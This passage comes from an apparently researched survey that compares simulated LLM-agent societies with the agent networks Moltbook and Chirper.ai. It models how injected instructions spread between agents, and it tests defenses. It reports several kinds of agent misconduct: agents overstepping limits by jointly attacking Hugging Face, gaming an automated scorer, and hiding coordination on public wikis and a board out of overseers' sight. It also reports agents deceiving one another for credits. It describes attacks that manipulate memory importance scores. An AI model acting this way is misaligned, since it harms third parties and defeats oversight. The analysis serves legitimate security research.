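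In the largest run, with a million agents, the image affected nearly all of them within 27 to 31 rounds. The paper's opening illustration describes this run as starting from one agent, but the researchers started with the image in 1,024 albums to reduce computation. Spreading from one agent to 1,024 would have taken about 17 more rounds even at the fastest possible rate. The total would still be very quick for a million agents, so the shortcut doesn't undermine the result.

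The use of an image is a bigger problem for comparisons with Moltbook, where agents mostly read text. Gu and colleagues also tried a written instruction designed to spread, and it affected no agents. They had optimized the image for the model the agents used. The image also worked in a population split between two models, but only after they had optimized it for both.

### A written instruction in a small town

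Eight months later, *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) showed that a harmful written instruction could spread from agent to agent. Lee and Tiwari simulated towns of 10 to 50 GPT-4o agents that talked in random pairs. One agent carried the instruction from the start. Before an agent spoke, the software retrieved three of its memories using Smallville's scores for recency, importance and relevance.

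The instruction reached all 10 agents in the smallest town after 4.7 turns, and all 50 in the largest after about 10.7. Lee and Tiwari conclude that it spreads more efficiently in larger populations, because it needed fewer turns per agent. But any exponential spread would need fewer turns per agent in a larger population. If every carrier passes the instruction to its partner, the number of carriers can double each turn, so a town of 10 needs at least four turns and a town of 50 at least six.

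The instruction spread only because it also manipulated the memory system. GPT-4o rated the basic version 1.94 out of 10 for importance, so higher-rated memories displaced it and it disappeared after three turns. The version that spread also influenced the rating and scored 10. Smallville's memory design therefore provided an unintended defense that was easy to defeat.

Lee and Tiwari tested defenses on small teams of agents that processed documents. Labeling each message with its sender's name reduced the success of attacks by only 5%. When they instead marked text from other agents with a special symbol, 76% of attacks still succeeded. Using both measures together stopped every attack in the test. The attacks were handwritten, and the researchers expect that automatically generated ones could get past labels. Moltbook's posts already carry the names of the agents that wrote them, but these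 results suggest that names alone would offer little protection.

### When an instruction spreads and when it dies out

Whether an instruction spreads depends on how many agents read it from each carrier and how likely each reader is to pass it on:

R = readers per carrier × chance that a reader passes it on

R is the average number of new carriers that each carrier creates. If R is above 1, the number of carriers grows at each step until few unaffected agents remain. If R is below 1, each step produces fewer new carriers than the last, and the expected total, including the first carrier, is 1/(1 − R). The numbers below are invented.

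| Readers per carrier | Chance of passing it on | R | Expected outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | 2 | 1,024 new carriers at the tenth step |
| 20 | 2% | 0.4 | Fewer than 2 carriers in total |
| 100 | 2% | 2 | 1,024 new carriers at the tenth step |
| 100 | 0.5% | 0.5 | 2 carriers in total |

An instruction that 98% of readers ignore dies out if each agent that passes it on has 20 readers, but spreads if each has 100. Judging whether a network is safe therefore requires knowing how many readers each agent has, as well as how likely each reader is to pass the instruction on.

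Gu and colleagues derived the same threshold for random pairs. In their model, a questioner that carries the image passes it on with probability β, and a carrier loses it with probability γ in each round. A carrier keeps the image for 1/γ rounds on average and asks the question in half of them, so:

R = β/(2γ)

The image dies out if β is no more than 2γ. Otherwise, the share of agents carrying it settles at 1 − 2γ/β. With β = 0.8 and γ = 0.1, 75% of agents end up as carriers. If carriers lost the image four times as fast, it would die out. A defense can therefore work by making agents less likely to accept an instruction or quicker to discard it. Gu and colleagues had no practical defense that would make the image die out, though limiting albums to two images slowed the spread considerably.

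### Counting attacks on Moltbook

The main evidence from Moltbook comes from Zhang and colleagues, who searched posts and comments from the site's first nine days for text patterns typical of attacks. They found 15,915 instances, equal to 3.3% of all posts and comments, although they round this to about 4%. They classified 61.5% of the instances as API injection, 31.9% as social engineering and 3.7% as prompt injection.

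Zhang and colleagues write that social engineering "far outperforms" prompt injection, but their percentages measure how often each type of attack appeared, not how often it worked. API injection, which the paper doesn't define clearly, was almost twice as common as social engineering.

The figure for prompt injection, about 590 instances, is especially uncertain. A separate scan in the same paper found 5,105 attempts to manipulate agents, including typical prompt-injection phrases, so prompt injection could be as common as social engineering (about 5,080 instances). The paper's main example of prompt injection is also a poor fit, since it is a post about a flaw in Moltbook's vote counting, with code to exploit it.

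Pattern matching can't distinguish an attack from a warning that describes one. It also can't identify who wrote a post, and the data include the days when the exposed database let outsiders post as other people's agents.

### Votes and replies are not effects

Zhang and colleagues also report that attack posts received six times the engagement of normal posts, measured only by votes. The difference in comments was much smaller.

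| | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | Text that matched attack patterns | 15,915 instances |
| Votes | Average score of attack posts and normal posts | 309.3 and 51.3 |
| Comments | Average number on attack posts and normal posts | 8.0 and 3.8 |
| Apparent compliance | Share of replies to attack posts | 4.9% |
| Confirmed effects | Actions by agents that had read an attack | None reported |

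A few very high scores could explain much of the difference in votes. Zhang and colleagues classify the site's four highest-scoring posts as social engineering, and each had between 585,886 and 730,718 points. If the average for attack posts includes all four, they account for more than half of the votes used to calculate it.

These scores are doubtful, like other vote totals from the site's launch, especially since the vote-counting flaw was publicly known. Three of the four authors were among the site's ten most active accounts, and each made about 19,000 to 26,000 posts and comments in nine days. The scores may therefore reflect automation or vote manipulation more than the appeal of the posts. Comments are a better measure, but 51.2% of comments on the site were exact copies of other comments, so even the twofold difference may be weak evidence of what persuades agents.

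The replies are the best evidence in these data of whether attack posts influenced other agents. Zhang and colleagues classified 17.0% of replies to attack posts as philosophical discussion, 7.5% as defensive and 4.9% as compliant. They conclude that training agents to be thoughtful also makes them easier to manipulate. But an agent can discuss an idea without adopting it, and a compliant reply doesn't prove that the agent carried out the instruction.

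One post in m/security could have provided better evidence. It contained a hidden instruction for agents to reply with a harmless code word, so each reply with that word would have suggested that an agent had followed the instruction. Zhang and colleagues describe the post but do not say how many agents replied with the code word.

*The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026) found that agents had posted passwords, API keys and recovery phrases for cryptocurrency wallets. These leaks are a security problem, but they don't settle the question either, because an agent can post a password by mistake, without another agent having asked for it.

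These figures allow only a rough estimate of R. An attack post with 8.0 comments, 4.9% of them compliant, gets about 0.4 compliant replies. If each compliant agent repeated the instruction in one new post that drew the same response, R would be 0.4 and the instruction would die out. If each wrote three such posts, R would be about 1.2 and the instruction would spread. The true value could be higher, because many agents read posts without replying, or lower, because agreeing with a post is easier than spreading it.

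### The search for an outbreak

Later laboratory tests suggest that an outbreak is possible. In *AgentWorm* (2026), a self-spreading attack on unmodified OpenClaw succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials across five language models. The trials ran in a controlled copy of the OpenClaw environment, without ordinary owners or competing posts that might have interfered.

How far an instruction spreads also depends on the model and on what the instruction asks for. Papadopoulos and colleagues placed one agent that promoted AI supremacy in a team of six coding agents. The idea spread among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Haiku 4.5. Harmless ideas generally spread more easily. Agents with no task of their own were more susceptible, which could matter on Moltbook. A short warning in an agent's instructions made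 that agent almost immune.

Imperfect defenses can stop an outbreak. In *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026), four changes to a system of six agents cut the success rate of attacks from 31.2% to 4.2%. A similar cut in the chance that an agent passes an instruction on would reduce R by a factor of more than seven.

Companies now treat self-spreading instructions as a practical concern. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its internal testing system had found such instructions in simulations, where agents copied them into their emails and files. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI saw no impact outside the simulated tools. In October, *AI Worms* (Mousicos, 2026) covered an Anthropic report that identified AI worms as a new cyber threat.

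As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public record of a harmful instruction spreading by itself across Moltbook or Chirper.ai. Papadopoulos and colleagues also found no very successful case on Moltbook. Smaller or hidden outbreaks may still have occurred, since an instruction could also spread through private messages or files on owners' computers, which the public data don't include.

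### Agents that recruited one another

The closest real cases happened outside agent-only social networks. Willison (2026) reports in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* that agents OpenAI was training made about 13,000 edits to a dormant German wiki in one week in June 2026. They left one another answers to timed tasks. When a moderator began deleting pages in alphabetical order, agents made backup copies with names starting with "ZZZ", and one posted a notice telling others where to look. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* that OpenAI has acknowledged the agents were its own. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes volunteers finding more such sites.

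A more serious case took place in July on a message board that was not public. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation but found a way to communicate. Roughly 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Once the attack was under way, over 90% of the 533 agents then active on the board quickly took part. One agent acted as a coordinator, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had assignments that traced back to it.

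Participation this high would be enough for an epidemic on almost any network, but these agents had a reason to cooperate. They were all taking the same kind of cybersecurity test, many had impossible tasks, and the group was looking for a way to fool the automated scorer. In their reasoning, the agents acknowledged that the attack was unethical but also treated it as useful to the group. Nobody had planted a malicious instruction. Moltbook's agents have different owners and no common test to pass, so the case shows how readily agents can recruit one another when they share a goal, but not what effect a stranger's post would have.

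### Attacks, their type and their spread

The simulations only loosely anticipated that attacks would occur, because the researchers supplied the attacker. Someone who knew only Reddit would have expected scams on Moltbook, but not posts that exploit how a language model reads its prompt. Security researchers had already described prompt injection by 2022, so the simulations' own contribution was to show that agents could pass an attack to one another.

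The simulations *missed* the type of attack, although the evidence is weak. Gu and colleagues used an optimized image, and Lee and Tiwari used text that overrode an agent's instructions. Neither simulation included the persuasive appeals that make up much of the flagged material on Moltbook. Human forums were a better guide, since online scams often rely on persuasion. A more accurate count of prompt injections could weaken this conclusion.

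Epidemic spread of harmful instructions is untested on Moltbook. The simulated agents had to talk to a partner every round, ran on one or two models, and could keep the harmful material in memory from one meeting to the next. Moltbook's agents run on many models and can ignore a post, and its threads are flat, so an instruction has few chances to spread through replies. The shared feed could offset this by showing one post to thousands of agents. With consent from Moltbook's operator and the agents' owners, researchers could measure the spread by posting a harmless code word and counting the agents that repeat it after seeing only another agent's copy.

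## Why some patterns carried over and others did not

The agents' set-up limits how far an invitation, an opinion or a harmful instruction can spread. The simulations and the public networks differ in at least seven ways that could matter.

| | Smallville | Project Sid | OASIS | Chirper.ai | Moltbook |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Full log, searched before each action | Memory module | Posts seen and past actions | Short record of actions and encounters | Whatever the agent or its owner saves |
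| Goals | Biographies and a few planted plans | Shared village goal or assigned personality | Profile of a real or invented user | Owner's persona, plus an instruction to pursue its own goals | Owner's persona and the site's checklist |
| Possible contacts | Agents nearby | Agents nearby | Authors of recommended posts | Authors in the feed or search results | Any author in the shared feed |
| Schedule | Continuous for two game days | Continuous for up to a few hours | Hourly chance of being online | Site activates each agent | Owner's timer or script |
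| Models | One | One company's | One per experiment | Site's choice, often one main model | Many, at the owners' choice |
| Open to outsiders | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Money at stake | None | None | None | None reported | Cryptocurrency tokens |

Nobody has varied the factors in this table one at a time on a public network. The best available evidence comes from edits to Moltbook's instruction files, a re-creation of Smallville's party and a newer simulation that mixed models from different companies. Memory needs attention first because the published descriptions of it contradict one another.

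### What counts as memory

Li and colleagues say that Moltbook's agents have "agent-level memory" and that those in Smallville, Project Sid and Chirper.ai do not, but they don't define the term. They may mean memory that belongs to the agent rather than to the site or the experiment. An OpenClaw agent's notes are stored on its owner's computer, whereas Smallville's logs were part of the simulation and Chirper.ai stores its agents' records itself. Their comparison would then be consistent, but it would only describe who holds the notes and wouldn't show that the other systems' agents lacked memory.

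OpenClaw lets a Moltbook agent keep information between sessions. *ZoneClaw* (2026), a paper on attacks against such agents' memory, describes text files, including MEMORY.md, that OpenClaw loads at the start of every session. Both the owner and the agent can edit these files, so the agent can save something it read on Monday and have it in its prompt on Tuesday. Zerhoudi and colleagues' claim that nothing persists between sessions is therefore too strong as a description of the software.

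It fits the Moltbook routine better. The lines that skill.md adds to an agent's heartbeat make the agent save only the time of its last check. Anything else is kept only if the agent or its owner writes it down, and nobody has counted how often that happens, so a Moltbook agent may have a detailed history of its contacts or none.

Chirper.ai lies between the two. *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents* reports that the site keeps each agent's own posts and actions, plus a short summary of whether its earlier encounters with another agent went well or badly, instead of a full history of them. *Are you in a Masquerade?* reports that the software also gradually refined each account's description of itself.

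Saved notes can measurably affect an agent, but only if they reach its prompt. Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, gave the language model DeepSeek a controlled history of past interactions and measured how its stated attitude changed. The attitude moved about 27% of the way toward the position in the latest interaction. Earlier interactions together had about 47% as much weight as the latest one, nearly all of it from the most recent few. In a separate test without a history, the attitude moved about 42% of the way. Memory therefore lets old conversations influence an agent, but it also reduces the influence of a new one.

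### Six edits to the instruction files

Moltbook's operator changed the site's instruction files several times while Zerhoudi and colleagues were collecting data. The researchers found 41 dated copies of the files in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages: 27 of skill.md, 12 of heartbeat.md and two of rules.md. They identified six changes between successive copies, then compared the site's activity in the seven days before and after each change, though only four days of data followed the last one.

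| Date in 2026 | Change | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Limit of 100 comments a day, at least 20 seconds apart | No visible effect |
| 5 February | Visits every 30 minutes instead of every four hours | Share of posts with a comment fell from 90.1% to 32.0% |
| 8 February | Limits on what agents can do in their first 24 hours | First-day actions per new agent fell by 88% |
| 14 February | Ban on cryptocurrency promotion in m/general | Daily token posts there fell by 83% |
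| 25 February | Math puzzle for new posts and looser rules on following | Daily posts rose by 160% |
| About 1 March | New checklist | Daily posts fell by 48% |

Zerhoudi and colleagues treat these as natural experiments. They conclude that hard limits change behavior immediately, while general advice has no effect until it becomes an explicit step in the checklist. This would explain much of the behavior on Moltbook. If agents ignored the threads they started because no step required them to look, their silence would be weak evidence of how agents behave when they have a reason to talk.

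The comparisons have no control group, however, because the same files applied to the whole site. The population was also growing fast, with 24,478 agents joining in the week before the limits on new agents and 68,629 in the week after. A difference between the two weeks could come from the limits or from the kind of agent arriving.

The flood of token-minting posts is a more specific problem, because it could have caused much of the change after all three February edits. It peaked on 9 February according to *MoltNet*, and on 11–12 February in the data from Zerhoudi and colleagues. Either date falls in the week after the first two edits and in the week before the third.

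The share of answered posts fell from 90.1% to 32.0% after the heartbeat became faster. Zerhoudi and colleagues say this happened because more frequent visits produced more posts than the commenters could handle. But agents that visit eight times as often also have eight times as many chances to comment. Minting posts could instead explain the drop. If they drew no comments and made up 64% of all posts that week, the share would fall by the same amount even if ordinary posts drew comments as often as before. That 64% is plausible because *MoltNet* found that minting made up 96% of posts on 9 February.

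The limits on new agents allowed three posts, 20 comments and one new community in the first 24 hours. First-day actions fell from 32.91 to 3.96 per agent, while first-day posts barely changed, from 3.78 to 3.57. Comments must have fallen from about 29 per agent to 0.4. The limit of 20 could have lowered the average by restricting a few extremely active newcomers. But the average of 3.57 posts is above the limit of three, so some new agents exceeded it. Thousands of new accounts that minted tokens and never commented would also produce these figures.

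The drop in token posts after the ban is weak evidence that the ban worked, because posts on other subjects in m/general fell almost as much. The week of "before" data also includes the flood, so a large drop was likely even if no one read the ban.

The limit on comments is the clearest example of a hard rule, and it had no visible effect. Heavy users seem to have ignored it. Li and colleagues attribute 166,624 comments to an account called EnronEnjoyer by 8 February. All accounts together had written only about 136,000 by the end of 31 January, so EnronEnjoyer must have written at least 30,000 in the next eight days, when the limit would have allowed 800. Either Moltbook did not enforce the limit or the account had a way around it.

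The dates are also uncertain. The math puzzle first appeared in the file on 25 February, but 60.3% of posts from the week before were already labeled "verified", and others were marked as failed. Moltbook may have started checking posts before it updated the file, or it may have labeled old posts later. It also loosened its rules on following at the same time, so the effects of the two changes can't be separated. After the change, most new posts remained "pending". Multiplying daily posts by the verified share gives about 7,300 verified posts a day before the change and 8,700 after it, a rise of only 19%.

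### What the new checklist changed

The early March edit matters most for comparisons with the simulations because it encouraged conversation. Under the new checklist, an agent's first priority was to reply to activity on its own posts. Agents were also supposed to upvote whatever they enjoyed and not to post merely because time had passed.

Posts fell from 33,868 to 17,616 a day, and Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute the drop directly to the line about unnecessary posting. The two requests for more social behavior had much weaker results. Authors took part in 13.1% of threads before the change and 12.7% after it. The share of comments with an upvote rose from 4.4% to 4.8%, but the share of posts with an upvote fell from 62.5% to 60.9%.

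These results don't fit the rule that agents do whatever is on the checklist. They are also very early. Zerhoudi and colleagues date the redesign to about 1 March but divide their data at 5 March, the day the archive captured it. So the "before" period may include several days of the new routine, which would hide part of any effect.

The distinction between hard limits and advice is also difficult to apply to the token ban. Zerhoudi and colleagues count the ban as a hard limit, but it was a sentence in skill.md, the kind of reference text they say agents ignore. They also give two explanations for why post authors were absent from their own threads. They say that the checklist lacked the necessary step, but also that the absence comes from the models themselves, because it persisted through all six edits.

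The instruction files very likely influence agents that follow them, since the text goes straight into their prompts, but the percentages in the table don't measure that influence. Moltbook's operator could measure it by randomly assigning agents to one of two versions of heartbeat.md and running both versions at the same time. Minting, growth and outages would affect both groups equally.

### Re-creating Smallville's party

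The row on possible contacts has better evidence, because Itkin could vary it directly. His method replaces each language-model agent with a simple formula. He first asked DeepSeek to make decisions about passing on an invitation and attending a party. He then fitted a curve in which the chance of telling someone rises with the strength of the tie:

P(tell) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b × tie strength))

The fit determines the numbers *a* and *b*. A second curve of the same kind gives the chance that an invited character attends. With these two curves, Itkin could simulate on a laptop how the invitation spread through a network of 25 characters over two days, without further calls to a language model.

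| Who can talk to whom | Characters who heard about the party |
|---|---|
| About 4 acquaintances each | about 7 |
| About 6 acquaintances each | 11.4 on average |
| About 10 acquaintances each | about 19 |
| Everyone can talk to everyone | 25 |
| Original Smallville run | 13 |

When each character had about six acquaintances, an average of 4.5 characters attended, close to the five in Smallville. Itkin calls the match only semi-quantitative because he did not have Smallville's relationship network and had to assume how many acquaintances each character had.

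In the original paper, the average Smallville agent knew four others at the start. With four acquaintances per character, the news in the re-creation reaches about seven characters, roughly half the published figure. But Smallville's agents kept meeting new people, whereas the network in the re-creation appears to be fixed. Six acquaintances may work because that is roughly the average number an agent knew while the news was spreading. Using six could also compensate for other differences, such as the re-creation's use of DeepSeek instead of GPT-3.5-turbo.

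As the network opened up, the audience grew from about seven characters to all 25, even though the characters' willingness to talk stayed the same. Smallville's figure of 13 therefore partly reflects the town's layout and starting friendships. It can't serve as a forecast for a site with a shared feed, where any agent may come across any other agent's post.

It would be wrong to expect news to reach every agent on Moltbook, though, because the last version of the re-creation assumes that characters who meet pass on the news at the rate in the fitted curve. A post on Moltbook has a large potential audience, but agents can ignore it and few reply, so having more possible contacts helps only if agents use them.

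Itkin applied the same method to OASIS, which has two kinds of feed. One resembles Reddit's ranking and shows everyone the same popular posts. The other selects posts by interest, so each community sees different posts. With one shared feed, a formula for a typical agent predicts the whole group well, because individual differences average out. The error shrinks in proportion to 1/√*N*, where *N* is the number of agents. With separate feeds, the members of a community share a distortion, so the error shrinks only in proportion to 1/√*B*, where *B* is the number of communities.

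Under Itkin's formulas, a population of 10,000 agents divides the error by 100 if they all share one feed, but only by five if they belong to 25 communities with separate feeds. Adding agents alone will therefore not make a simulation a better guide to a divided network. Moltbook is probably closer to the shared feed, since a few featured communities receive most of the attention, but Itkin did not test his formulas on data from the site.

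### Mixing models

Smallville ran on one model and Project Sid on one company's models, while the owners of Moltbook's agents choose their own. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of models matters. They ran five copies of a simulated town with more than 40 locations and over 120 tools for 15 days. Each copy started with ten agents in the same roles, with the same resources and the same rules against theft, violence and arson. Four of the towns each used a different model for all ten agents, and the fifth mixed all four models.

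| Model | Survivors in its own town | Rule-breaking actions in its own town | Rule-breaking actions in the mixed town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 0% | 0.04% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 of 10 | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 of 10 | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 10 | 0.4% | 0.5% |

Agents could die by running out of energy or by a vote of the other agents. All the agents in the Grok town died within four days, and three of the ten in the mixed town survived. Any agent at the town hall could propose a rule, which took effect with 70% support. Claude's town cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% of them in favor, and added 32 articles to its constitution, while GPT-5-mini's town had the same hall but never voted.

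The choice of model clearly affected how agents behaved in these towns. It is harder to credit or blame the companies behind the models, because Akkil and colleagues tested cheaper versions, not the companies' strongest models. The ranking also depends on the measure. Claude's agents broke no rules in their own town, but they had the most confirmed cases of deception. In 18 of these cases, an agent asked others for credits while falsely claiming to have run out.

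Akkil and colleagues also conclude that an agent's conduct depends on its neighbors. The best evidence is that Grok's agents broke the rules about a tenth as often in the mixed town. Retaliation could explain this, because an agent with nine violent neighbors has many more attacks to answer than one in a calmer group.

The evidence for the other models is weak. Claude's increase from 0% to 0.04% consists of three actions out of 8,168. Two agents running on Gemini committed 216 of the mixed town's 237 violations, but a third agent on the same model committed only three. With two or three agents per model, one unusual agent can determine the result. The published figures come from one representative run of each town, although Akkil and colleagues report that repeated runs had the same general outcome.

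A single-model simulation is therefore a weak basis for forecasting behavior on Moltbook. In the letter game, models differed in how easily a minority could overturn a convention. The towns suggest that combining models can produce behavior that no single-model run would reveal. Moltbook's public data don't include the model behind most accounts, so researchers can't yet separate the model's effect from that of the owner's instructions.

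### Did researchers build agents to be sociable?

Zerhoudi and colleagues offer one explanation for why Moltbook differs from the simulations. Researchers gave their simulated agents goals, memory and a social setting to draw out social behavior, whereas Moltbook gives its agents a short routine. On this view, the simulations made agents seem more social than they would be without such help.

In Smallville, John Lin's opening biography says that he and his colleague Tom Moreno like to discuss local politics. One of the paper's examples of news spreading is a conversation between them about Sam's candidacy for mayor. The researchers made that conversation likely by writing the biography, although they did not write the conversation itself. Altera's villagers similarly had a shared goal before they divided up the work.

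But Moltbook also tells its agents that communities need participation and urges each one to "be the friend who shows up". Chirper.ai uses its standing prompt to tell agents to build relationships. Sociable instructions alone therefore can't explain why the simulations and the networks differed, especially as Moltbook agents did not return to their own threads more often when the checklist made replying their first task.

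The software's control over contact is a more likely explanation. In Smallville's conversations and in the opinion studies, the software made the other agent respond. On Moltbook, an agent may never return to the thread, and it doesn't have to answer if it does. The simulations showed what happens when two agents converse, but they gave little information about how often agents would start or continue a conversation when they could leave.

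When a pattern depends on contact between agents that the researchers' software guaranteed in the simulation, its absence from Moltbook leaves the simulation *untested*. *Contradicted* is a more reasonable verdict if agents on Moltbook have that contact and are asked for the behavior, but still don't show it. The March checklist could have been such a case, but four days of data are too few to rely on.

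### People in the simulations, owners on the networks

Another explanation is that researchers were modeling people and never meant to forecast how deployed agents would behave. Someone simulating a village has no reason to include an absent owner, a cryptocurrency scheme or a bill for running the model. Goyal and colleagues make the related point that simulations lack independent operators with competing intentions.

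This explanation accounts well for mass minting and abandoned accounts. Both are rated *missed* rather than *contradicted* because a simulation without owners produced no findings about owners' behavior that Moltbook could contradict.

The explanation is less convincing for behavior that comes from the language model. A human biography changes the prompt but not the underlying model, and Moltbook's owners write personas too. The excessive politeness of Smallville's agents was a defect in a simulation of people, but it turned out to be a fair guide to agents because the researchers had observed real behavior of language-model agents.

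A study's results can therefore be contradicted whatever its purpose was. If agents with human personas adopted one another's interests in a simulation, it is fair to ask whether agents on a public site do the same. Human data can still matter as one of the simulation's conditions. OASIS gave some agents the profiles and follow links of real users, so a result that depends on those links remains untested on a site with a different network.

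### Conditions that never arose on Moltbook

The remaining explanation is that Moltbook lacked the conditions the simulated patterns depended on. Its agents had no cafe to visit, no village to build and no points to win by agreeing on a letter. This accounts for more of the misses than the other two explanations do, and for most of the *untested* verdicts.

It is also too easy to blame a failed forecast on a difference in conditions. Any two settings differ in so many ways that a defender of a simulation can always find a missing condition afterward. No field result could then count against any simulation, and a successful match would be only weak evidence for one.

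A stricter rule avoids this by letting a missing condition excuse a simulation only if someone has shown that the condition changes the result, or if the pattern could not arise without it. Whom an agent can contact qualifies, because it changed the audience for Smallville's invitation from about seven characters to all 25. Information about what others are doing qualifies when the pattern is division of labor, because Altera's villagers lost their stable roles without it. A difference such as Minecraft's blocky landscape would not qualify unless an experiment showed that it mattered.

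The rule also supports treating Project Sid's political results as untested. Claude's town passed dozens of proposals in a hall where votes were binding, and Moltbook has no binding votes. But GPT-5-mini's agents stayed silent in the same surroundings, so binding votes don't guarantee self-government. Giving them to Moltbook's agents could confirm Project Sid's results or contradict them.

Memory is the hardest case, and it affects the only pattern marked *contradicted*, that agents take on the interests of those they talk to. Isabella's log kept her neighbors' suggestions, and Park and colleagues never tested whether her interests would have changed without the log. Still, a conversation can't directly change an agent's later posts if no trace of it reaches a later prompt.

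Li and colleagues found no such change on Moltbook, but they could not see which agents kept notes. An agent that saved only the time of its last visit could not carry a conversation over to the next one. Their test of votes has a similar weakness, because many agents may never have gone back to see how their posts had scored. The checklist did not include checking replies to an agent's own posts until March, nearly a month after their data end.

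The *contradicted* verdict is therefore provisional. It holds if a good share of the accounts in the test saved what they had read and saw how others had responded. If most did not, the Smallville result is *untested*. To settle the question, researchers could repeat the test on agents that kept a record of their conversations, if owners shared their agents' memory files.
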